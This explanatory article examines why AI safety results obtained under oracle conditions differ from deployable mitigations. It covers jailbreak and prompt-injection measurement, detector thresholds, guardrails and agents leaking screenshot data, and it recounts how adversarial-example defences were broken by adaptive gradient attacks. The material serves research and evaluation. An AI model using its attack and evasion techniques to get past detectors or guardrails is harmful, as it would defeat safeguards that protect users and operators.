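# The gap between diagnostic safety results and deployable mitigations

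## What are diagnostic results, oracle conditions and mitigations?

In AI safety research, a diagnostic result shows where a failure occurs, or what a developer could gain if some obstacle were removed, but doesn't supply a usable remedy. A mitigation is a measure that reduces harm in real use and whose drawbacks are stated. A team that discovers which step of an email assistant leaks passwords has a diagnostic result. It has a mitigation once it can stop the leak for real customers and say how many ordinary emails the fix delays.

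Diagnostic results can differ greatly from deployable mitigations, because safety experiments often run under conditions that no product has in use. The researchers know which inputs are harmful because they chose them. They may have the full list of attacks before they build the defence, or tune a setting on the same data they later use to evaluate it. Findings from such experiments can be correct and valuable, but citing them as working defences is misleading.

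Much of the evidence concerns large language models, which power chatbots and agents. Agents can also take actions, such as sending email or running commands. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help its developer built it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on most such requests. A prompt injection is text planted in material the model reads, such as a web page or an invoice, that makes the model act against its user's intent. It usually comes from a third party.

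### Attacks and success rates

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal threat model for jailbreaks, consisting of a criterion for which responses count as undesirable, a distribution of harmful requests that attackers might make, and a set of conditions covering the attacker's resources, information and constraints. Changing any of these can make the same defence look strong or useless.

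Researchers can test a defence with static or adaptive attacks. A static attack set is a fixed list collected before the defence existed and reused unchanged. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. Static sets take little effort to use and make results easy to compare, but a real attacker who meets a new defence will change tactics, and adaptive attacks have broken many defences that did well on static sets.

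The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result. Repeated attempts alone can make this rate very high. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an earlier study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own jailbreak method and 0.31 for a rival. For its own method, the study had drawn 392 responses to each harmful request and judged only the most promising one. For the rival, it had drawn a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of getting through on one try, the chance that at least one of 392 tries gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The team also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to one of the safest models in another study, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in that other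 study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

### Detectors and their error rates

Many defences rely on a detector, a program that scores how suspicious each input looks and flags those that score above a threshold. Its true-positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector separates two groups across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. For example, if 5% of harmless inputs score above every attack and the other 95% score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.95. But an operator who can tolerate only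 1% false alarms must set the threshold within that top 5%, where it is too high to catch any attacks.

Real detectors show milder forms of the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four models and twelve families of jailbreak. For some attack families, a detector had a high AUROC but a low true-positive rate at a strict threshold. Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. One detector, with a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated instruction dataset, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead controlled false alarms better, and this correction exposed many of the gaps in detection.

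The same two error rates matter for the judge, the person or (more often) program that decides whether an attack succeeded. If α is the true success rate, the rate that an experimenter should expect to measure is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR and FPR are the judge's true- and false-positive rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that attackers really do break half the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge's mistakes fall differently on the two systems, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. An experimenter never sees α directly, only what the judge reports.

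### A gate with and without perfect labels

An oracle condition is an experimental condition that gives the defence or the attacker information or abilities it would not have in real use. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much such a condition can change a result.

Suppose a laboratory finds an intervention that cuts the rate of harmful answers to harmful prompts from 60% to 3%, but also spoils 20% of the harmless answers it affects, perhaps by turning them into refusals. The laboratory wants to apply it only to harmful prompts, so it runs the experiment using the true label of every prompt. The rate of harmful answers falls to 3% and no harmless answers are spoiled. This is an oracle condition, because users do not label their prompts. A product needs a gate, which is a detector that switches the intervention on when it flags a prompt as harmful. Suppose the gate flags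 80% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. Attackers later learn to rephrase their requests, and the share of harmful prompts it flags falls to 20%.

| Condition (invented figures) | Harmful answers to harmful prompts | Harmless answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60% | 0% |
| Intervention on every prompt | 3% | 20% |
| Perfect labels | 3% | 0% |
| Gate: 80% caught, 5% misfires | 14.4% | 1% |
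| Same gate under attack: 20% caught | 48.6% | 1% |

With a catch rate t, the harm rate is t × 3% + (1 − t) × 60%, which gives 2.4% + 12% = 14.4% at t = 0.8 and 0.6% + 48% = 48.6% at t = 0.2. The share of spoiled answers is the misfire rate times 20%. The gate therefore keeps a fraction t of the improvement seen with perfect labels. The diagnostic result and the mitigation differ only in the detector, which the original experiment did not test.

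The formula assumes that the intervention works equally well on every prompt. That may be false, and the benefit smaller, if the prompts that get past the obstacles attackers usually face are also the ones that resist the intervention. Harmful prompts are also usually rare, so the gate can spoil many more harmless answers than it prevents harmful ones. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the working gate prevents 456 harmful answers per million prompts and spoils 9,990 harmless ones, about 22 for each harmful answer prevented. Under attack, it prevents only 114 and still spoils 9,990.

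*PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of editing a model's internal activations, includes one such gated method, Conditional Activation Steering. When the gate fires, the method pushes the model's activations towards refusal; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. The experimenters chose the gate configuration that best separated harmful from harmless prompts on a validation set, using a score that balances missed attacks against false alarms. The gate has to classify new prompts without their labels, so the results include its errors. It is a separate question whether a gate chosen on one set of prompts would remain accurate on real traffic or against people trying to evade it.

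### What an oracle gives away

Perfect labels are only one of several advantages an experiment can give the method it tests. In each case below, the researchers openly state the advantage they provided, and several also measure what happens without it.

*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) studies a gate that allows or blocks the actions of agents that read both images and text. Its main results could have depended on idealised labels, so the study repeated the comparison with labels from a working parser. The gate's decisions differed in 117 cases, and in each one the parser's labels led it to block an action that perfect labels would have allowed. Using the parser therefore made the agents somewhat less useful but no less secure. However, the comparison covered only inputs that the parser could read, which are presumably the easier ones.

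*VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed screenshots to four commercial models acting as agents and checked whether sensitive text, such as a card number, ended up in a note or an email that the agent wrote. Personal data leaked in 78.8% of cases. The researchers then simulated a rule that blocks any tool call containing the exact string they had planted, and leakage fell to 0.8%. They call this an upper bound and not a complete defence, since a real system does not know the secret string beforehand. The result also doesn't measure whether the agent can still finish its task. The rule blocks the whole note or email rather than removing the card number, so even this idealised version would leave most of the tasks undone.

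The same study also tested a mitigation that a developer could ship, a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) telling the agent not to transcribe personal data. The prompt reduced leakage to 2.0%, nearly as low as the rule with advance knowledge, but in 94.2% of cases the agent made no tool call. Wang and colleagues describe the prompt as suppression and warn against reading it as a repair that preserves the agent's usefulness. The prompt was less effective for screenshots containing harmful requests, where it reduced copying from 85.5% to 52.6%.

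Advance knowledge can also help with training. *SecPO* (2026), a method for defending against prompt injection, starts from a hypothetical ideal model that behaves normally on clean inputs and answers injected inputs as if the injection were absent. During training, the developer has the clean version of each input and can feed it to the undefended model to see what the ideal answer would look like. This oracle supplies the training target, but the trained model must then handle injections without it.

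*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) examines situations in which a normally cautious action becomes dangerous. In one, a background process is writing heavily to a file server during a scheduled archiving job, so the cautious response is to log it and wait. Then a monitor reports that the process is overwriting thousands of files with what looks like encrypted data. Waiting is now harmful, but "log and wait for review" still looks safe to anyone who sees only the proposed action.

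Choi and Kwon wrote 24 such scenarios by hand and used them to test three guardrails that receive only the action: a filter for forbidden commands, a commercial-grade safety classifier, and a language model applying a fixed policy. None of the three caught any of the traps. A fourth guardrail, the same language model given the full state of the world as well as the action, caught all 24 and blocked none of the 24 correct responses. They label it an "upper-bound control", report it separately and exclude it from their headline figure.

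That labelling seems right. The catch rate stayed perfect when a different language model served as the judge, so the result does not depend on one judge. But every scenario has the same structure, and each gives the judge the one reading it needs to decide. A monitor in a real data centre would have to pick that reading out of many others, some of them wrong. The experiment does not test this, and it is presented as evidence of the value of state information, not of how often such traps occur in deployed agents.

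*An ideal value function.* A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proposes to steer the model by allowing only next tokens for which the value function V is at least some threshold c. V is the probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the prompt and the text so far, including that token.

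The attraction is a guarantee about needless interference. Let p be the probability that the unmodified model answers a given prompt safely. Then, among answers that would have been safe anyway, the share that the filter disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) × the average of (1 − p)/p,

with the average taken over the prompts behind those safe answers. If p were 0.9 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.3 would disturb at most 4.8% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.5 at most 11.1%. The proof treats the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, as a gambler's fortune, rescaled to start at 1. Among answers that end safely, this fortune behaves like a fair game, in which the expected next value is always the current one. A result called Ville's inequality says that a non-negative fair game starting at 1 reaches a level k with probability at most 1/k. For V to fall below c, the fortune has to climb above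 a level fixed by c and p, and the bound follows.

All of this requires the true V, which nobody has. In practice, Einbinder and colleagues estimate V with a small classifier trained on the model's internal states. This estimate need not behave like a fair game, so the guarantee can fail. They acknowledge this and add a calibration step for real use, in which they take a held-out set of prompts with safe answers and adjust c until the rate of needless interventions stays within a chosen limit. In their experiments, the measured rate closely followed that limit.

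The calibrated version is a real but narrow step from diagnosis towards mitigation. Its guarantee limits interference with safe answers, for new prompts that resemble the held-out ones. It does not guarantee that the filter will stop unsafe answers, and the theorems about improved safety still assume the true V. The limits in some of the tests were also loose. In one comparison, with settings matched to a rival method, the share of harmless answers on a standard dataset rose from 84% to 93.5%, but the limit let the filter alter up to 45% of the answers that would have been safe without it, though an altered answer may still be a good one.

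Choosing a detector's threshold on the test data is an oracle condition that is easy to miss, because the detector itself stays the same. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set a threshold for each of three public prompt-injection detectors on a clean benchmark, aiming for 1% false alarms, and then kept it fixed while the attacks changed. Across detectors and types of attack, the share of missed attacks ranged from 1% to 97%. Re-tuning the threshold on each new set of attacks would have required labelled examples, which an operator doesn't have for attacks that have yet to arrive. The detectors gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of 1% or less, so a threshold that caught most of them would have to be close to zero.

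*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) applies a similar restriction. It tests a detector on jailbreaks from an unseen source, but the experimenters set the detection threshold using only data from known sources. They choose the lowest threshold that keeps alarms on known material within limits fixed beforehand.

The oracles described so far make the defence look better than it is. An oracle can also help the attacker, as a perfect judge would, and this makes the test harder for the defence. People routinely strip the refusals from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, accepts that this will happen and trains such models so that, once stripped, they answer requests about chemical and biological hazards fluently but with critical errors. Russinovich considers the test relevant to deployment when the attack is developed afresh against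 the defended model itself. Under such attacks, seven of the eight models tested met the success criteria set in advance, with fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of their answers.

An attacker can still ask many times and try to pick out the good answers, but success depends on being able to recognise one. When attackers who couldn't check correctness chose among four answers from one defended model, Qwen3-14B, they got an answer without an identified fatal flaw for at most 18% of prompts. A stronger attack pools 64 answers and assembles a procedure from the parts. Without an oracle to check correctness, it produced a fully correct procedure for 4.2% of prompts. This rose to 16.1% with an oracle that could check half of the critical elements, and to 41.7% with one that could check all of them.

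This is a good way to report a defence because readers can look up the result for the attacker they are worried about. It also shows the defence's limits. On another model, Qwen3.5-27B, pooling 64 answers recovered usable procedures for 62.5% of the prompts tested, without an oracle. The claims also exclude attackers who have their own source of correct information. In a side test, a text classifier trained on correct labels helped attackers slightly more than the limit Russinovich had set in advance. Russinovich classifies this as an "out-of-threat-model upper bound" rather than a failure, because the attackers in the threat model lack those labels. If real attackers could get such labels, the result would count as a failure.

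### From a method to a product

Removing every oracle from an experiment is not enough to make it evidence about a product. Method-level evidence concerns a technique in general and usually comes from public models and code, while deployment-level evidence concerns one product as its operator has configured it and as people use it. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which steers models away from unsafe internal states, notes that showing the method works at production grade would require access to the internals of the most advanced models and evaluation at deployment scale, and leaves both to future work.

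Plenty of evidence falls in between. Wang and colleagues tested commercial models, so their study is closer to deployment than most, but they simulated the email and note-taking tools and used synthetic screenshots. A company's actual assistant might have filters that the experiment lacked, or it might take longer chains of actions, with more points where information could leak.

### What diagnostic results are good for

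A diagnostic result can locate a cause. In the screenshot study, 78.1% of the cases with personal data leaked through the tool call alone, while the visible reply looked clean. Anyone who inspected only replies would have missed nearly all of the leaks, and developers now know to check the tool call. Choi and Kwon similarly examined why models stick to a usually safe action after new facts have made it harmful. They asked three models to predict the consequences of that action, and in 84.7% of the failures the model predicted the harm correctly. Teaching models more about consequences would therefore address only a minority of these failures.

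An oracle condition can also bound what is achievable. If the oracle helps the defence, the result is an upper limit on how well that defence can work. For example, the perfect-label row of the gate table shows that no detector can get harm below 3% with that intervention. If the oracle helps the attacker, the result is closer to the worst case, and a defence that survives has passed a harder test than an attacker without that help would pose.

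Oracle results are probably most dependable for ruling out interventions that won't work, because failure under an oracle condition carries over to real use in a way that success does not. If an intervention does not reduce harm even with perfect labels, there is no need to build the gate. The same reasoning applies to attacks. Russinovich gave attackers the judge's own verdicts and let them search for a simple edit that would switch off the false answers. The best candidates beat random edits by at most about nine percentage points. An attacker without those verdicts should expect to do no better with this method, although the pooled answers from Qwen3.5-27B show that there may be an easier one.

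## Why did most defences against adversarial examples fail?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-studied kind, an attacker slightly alters the pixels of a photograph that a classifier labels correctly, so that it looks the same to a person but gets a different label. Researchers have written hundreds of papers about preventing this, but most of the defences that outsiders examined closely did not work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

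Three public image datasets appear repeatedly in this history. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten classes such as truck and frog, and ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand classes.

### How a gradient attack works

A classifier scores each class, and a loss function L(x, y) measures how badly those scores for image x fit the true label y. During training, a developer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. This gradient shows whether slightly increasing each colour value in the image would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.

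The attacker also works within a budget, which limits how much the picture may change so that it still looks the same. The most common budget, L∞, limits how far any single colour value may move. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit ε is 8/255, or 8 steps on the colour scale of 0 to 255, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. An L2 budget instead limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and an L0 budget limits the number of pixels changed.

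The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random image within the budget and repeats one step, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give in a general form. For an L∞ budget it is

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj_B(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y))).

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current image, keeps only its signs, and moves every colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. Proj_B then moves any value outside the permitted range B back to the edge of that range. After enough rounds, the label that an undefended network gives the image usually changes. The fast gradient sign method, a faster but weaker attack, takes only one large step.

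Such small changes are enough because their effects add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving each one by ε in the direction that increases the loss raises the loss, to a first approximation, by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

All of this assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the network's design and weights. The assumption is fair because most of the defences below were claimed to withstand such an attacker.

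### Defensive distillation

If attackers follow gradients, shrinking the gradients looks like a sensible defence. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, did this by changing the last layer of the network, the softmax, which turns the raw class scores z (the logits) into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

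Papernot and colleagues trained one network at a high temperature T, which flattens its probabilities. They used those probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, then ran the second network at T = 1.

They tested defensive distillation on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, trying to turn each image into each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network. They used an existing attack that makes large changes to at most 112 of an image's values. At a distillation temperature of T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the method also stopped the fast gradient sign attack.

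That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explained the low success rates. Training at T = 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner found that the average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits stay large, and the softmax gives one class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

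If a network gives two classes logits of 500 and 0 (invented numbers), the slope of the winning probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), or about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number to hold. Dividing both logits by 100 makes them 5 and 0 and gives a slope of 0.0066, which is usable. The division does not change which logit is larger, so every image keeps its label. An attacker can therefore do the division in a private copy of the network, follow the recovered gradient, and submit the resulting image to the original network.

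With that change and two smaller ones, Carlini and Wagner's version of the original attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images against a distilled network, altering 36 pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an undefended network. They note that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

Defences that hide gradients generally fail because they don't change which images the network mislabels. An adversarial example exists if the network mislabels any image within the perturbation budget, whether or not the gradient leads to that image. Flattening the gradient blocks attacks that follow it directly, but an attacker can still find the mislabelled images by repairing the gradient or searching without it.

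*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, August 2016) demonstrated both routes. Its three new gradient attacks, one for each kind of budget, found adversarial examples for every image tried on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner also made adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and these fooled the distilled network too, without any gradient from it. Raising the temperature had made the old attack fail more often, but it had essentially no effect on how much the new L2 attack had to change an image (a correlation of −0.05).

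Distillation helped a little. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average L2 change an attack needed from 0.33 to 0.60, though both are small. The fast gradient sign attack also kept failing even after the division trick, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The original 0.45% was a correct measurement of one attack, but a developer could infer almost nothing from it about how distillation would perform against other attacks.

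### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The first attacker did not know that a detector was present, the second knew its type and training method but not its parameters, and the third knew everything about it.

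Six of the ten defences performed significantly worse than their authors believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of them. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Grosse and colleagues built one of the more promising detectors by retraining a classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. It caught 98.5% of adversarial digits from a strong attack aimed at the original classifier. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the retrained classifier. The attack succeeded every time and needed to change the images only about 10% more than before. On CIFAR-10, about which Grosse and colleagues had made no claims, the detector could catch 70% of attacks only by also flagging 40% of ordinary images.

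The detector had learned the traces that one attack leaves on one network. An informed attacker adds the detector to the loss function and searches for an image that the network mislabels and the detector accepts. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe the difference in terms of who moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method first, its outputs follow a fixed distribution, and a defender can collect samples and learn to recognise them. Training a detector on past attacks assumes this order. If the defender moves first, the attacker can adapt to the defence, so there is no fixed distribution to learn.

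### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 researchers routinely tested defences with iterative white-box attacks, and many new defences seemed to survive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design deprives an attacker of useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, each within the threat model specified in the defence's own paper.

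Thermometer encoding is one defence that includes a step with no useful gradient. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code changes in jumps as the value rises and stays constant between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran images through the real encoding but computed gradients as if it were a smooth function. These gradients were slightly wrong at each step, but accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps.

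Other defences add randomness, for instance by resizing and padding each image differently every time. A gradient computed for one random draw then misleads the attacker about the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws. Still others, including PixelDefend, first "purify" the image through a long chain of computations in which gradients vanish or explode. Because purification should barely change the image, the attacker can compute gradients as if it left the image unchanged.

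The original tests had missed these options for fairly ordinary reasons. The test of stochastic activation pruning, a randomised defence, used an attack with only a single gradient step. The test of random resizing used a small fixed set of random patterns, and the paper proposing it dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Averaging over the patterns made that attack practical, and accuracy fell to zero.

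The table gives accuracy under attack for some of these defences and for two that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested in 2020.

| Defence | Re-tested by | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| Strongest of five image transformations | Athalye and colleagues | over 60% | 0% |
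| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs for evaluators. A white-box attack should never be weaker than an attack without access to the weights, because a white-box attacker can do everything the other attacker can. An attack allowed to change the image without limit should always succeed, since it can replace the whole image. If a single-step attack beats a many-step one, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack has got stuck.

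At least one paper reported such a symptom in its own defence. Adversarially trained thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy against the white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial examples generated on another model. The paper still reported the 80%, even though the lower figure was evidence that the white-box attack, its main test, was too weak.

### Thirteen defences that had tried adaptive attacks

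Researchers quickly learned that a defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, and by 2020 nearly every new defence paper included something it called one. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and broke them all. They chose the defences before they knew the results and reported every case, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. The 2018 study is closer to such an estimate because it covered a whole category of papers at one conference.

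Breaking the defences required no new techniques, and the problem has been described as "methodological rather than technical". Defenders had often tested their defence with an attack adapted to a different one, or had stopped looking for a successful attack too soon.

K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Its designers wanted the resulting jumps in the network's output to make gradients useless to attackers. They tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples from other networks. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 small random changes to the image, and accuracy under attack fell from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%. This network had also been adversarially trained, which gives real protection on its own, so the extra defence had made it worse, probably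 because the jumps had also weakened the attacks used in training.

The defence based on error-correcting codes combined several networks so that their errors would cancel out. The paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. The paper presented the accuracy curve that includes this result as evidence that the defence did not hide gradients. However, the code took logarithms and exponentials in a numerically unstable sequence, which hid the gradient, and removing the superfluous steps restored it.

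The Odds Are Odd proposed a detector that checks whether an image's scores change unusually under random noise, and reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues then made adversarial images whose scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class and stayed stable under noise. The detector caught none of them, so it flagged these adversarial images less often than harmless ones.

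Tramèr and colleagues contacted the groups behind all thirteen defences. One group did not reply, and all the others accepted that the attacks worked, so bad faith seems a poor explanation for the failures. A defender has to argue that no attack works, since a single successful one is enough to break the defence, but it is natural to stop looking when one's own attack fails.

### Can AI agents break defences unaided?

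Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini and colleagues tested a similar claim in March 2025. They collected 51 working implementations of published image defences and added 24 that Google researchers had rewritten in simple form for a course. They gave a language-model agent each defence's code and 1,000 images, and the agent had to write a program that attacked the defence. An attack succeeded if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half.

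The best agent on the real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 (21%), along with 13 of the 24 teaching versions. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the teaching versions (75%) but only about 13% of the real defences. Carlini and colleagues had helped the agents by dividing the work into four stages. General-purpose coding agents without that structure broke none.

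Most of the failures came before the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22. It then carried out a one-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks.

The 21% is a poor guide to late 2026 because it measures how well models from early 2025 handled messy old code. Carlini and colleagues noted at the time that agents had improved from 4% to 55% on a standard programming benchmark in under a year. No newer run on the same 51 defences seems to be public. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a researcher could afford to try an agent on a new defence before publishing it, though a failed attack would prove little about whether the defence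 is robust. Carlini and colleagues also suggested a similar benchmark for jailbreak defences, many of which have failed against adaptive attackers in much the same way.

### Adversarial training and its price

Of the nine defences from 2018, the two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that solve

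min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where the average runs over the training images and δ over all changes within the budget. PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner problem, and ordinary training handles the outer one. The method changes the labels that the network assigns around each training image, so it removes adversarial examples instead of obstructing the search for them. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the best-known version, by Madry and colleagues, it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, and they could not refute what its authors had claimed.

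Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarially robust classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at the same L∞ budget. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a newer add-on that raised one adversarially trained network's combined score across attacks by 4.99 percentage points, again with some loss of ordinary accuracy.

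RobustBench scores every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. The methods compute new attacks for each model, which makes the test much harder than reusing old attack images. But nobody redesigns the methods for an unusual defence, and attacks redesigned in this way broke the thirteen defences in 2020. It is therefore safer to read 75.28% as an upper limit on the model's robustness within this budget.

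Robustness papers report accuracy on ordinary images but rarely compare it with an undefended network's accuracy, as Bunzel does. The model with 75.28% robust accuracy gets 93.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right, while the best undefended model gets 99.5%, so the robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on these images. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average loss in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes, it was 17.5 points, or 14.0 for the ten models with an exact match.

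Whether this loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose one image in a thousand is an attack and the best undefended model gets every attacked image wrong. Out of a million images, the robust model gets about 750 of the attacked ones right but makes about 59,000 more mistakes than the undefended model on the others, or 78 for each successful attack prevented. An operator might accept that if a successful attack could crash a car, but surely not if it could only misfile a photo in an album.

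Athalye and colleagues also note that training on L∞ attacks gives only limited robustness under other distance measures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) makes the same criticism eight years later and adds that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models.

### Randomised smoothing

All the evidence so far comes from attacks, and a failed attack never proves that a better one does not exist. Certified defences offer a proof. In randomised smoothing, the operator adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common label and pB that of the runner-up, the returned label cannot change for any alteration of the image with L2 length less than

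R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case for an attack that shifts the image by a distance r. The leading label's probability cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and the runner-up's cannot rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The label cannot change until these bounds meet, which in the example happens at r = 0.64, where both equal 50%. The argument uses nothing about the network except the two probabilities, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet and holds whether or not the network's gradients are obscure.

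*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for smoothing with Gaussian noise and used it to certify an ImageNet classifier. The classifier labelled 49% of test images correctly with a proof that no change of L2 length below 0.5 would alter the label. Randomized smoothing was the first approach to provide useful guarantees at ImageNet's scale.

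An L2 length of 0.5 is small, however. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, it moves each colour value by about a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see. Even on the smaller CIFAR-10 images, an attacker who uses the whole L∞ budget of 8/255 moves an L2 distance of 1.74, well outside the example's radius of 0.64. More noise can widen the radius, but it also makes images harder to classify, which lowers pA. The operator also has to estimate the probabilities by running the network many times per image, so each certificate takes a lot of computation and has a small chance of being wrong.

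A certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) constructs misclassified images around which a smoothed classifier has a certified radius, so the proof guarantees the wrong label within that radius. A certificate also doesn't cover kinds of change other than the one it was designed for. As *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) explains, ordinary Gaussian smoothing protects a ball of equal radius in all directions, and researchers have had to devise other kinds of noise for other shapes. Cropping a photograph or rotating it by a few degrees can take it far outside the ball.

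### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues made the broadest objection to this line of work. They argued that papers on small perturbations have mostly studied "toy games" that match no specific security concern. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped introduce both the fast gradient sign attack and adversarial training, so the criticism came partly from inside the field.

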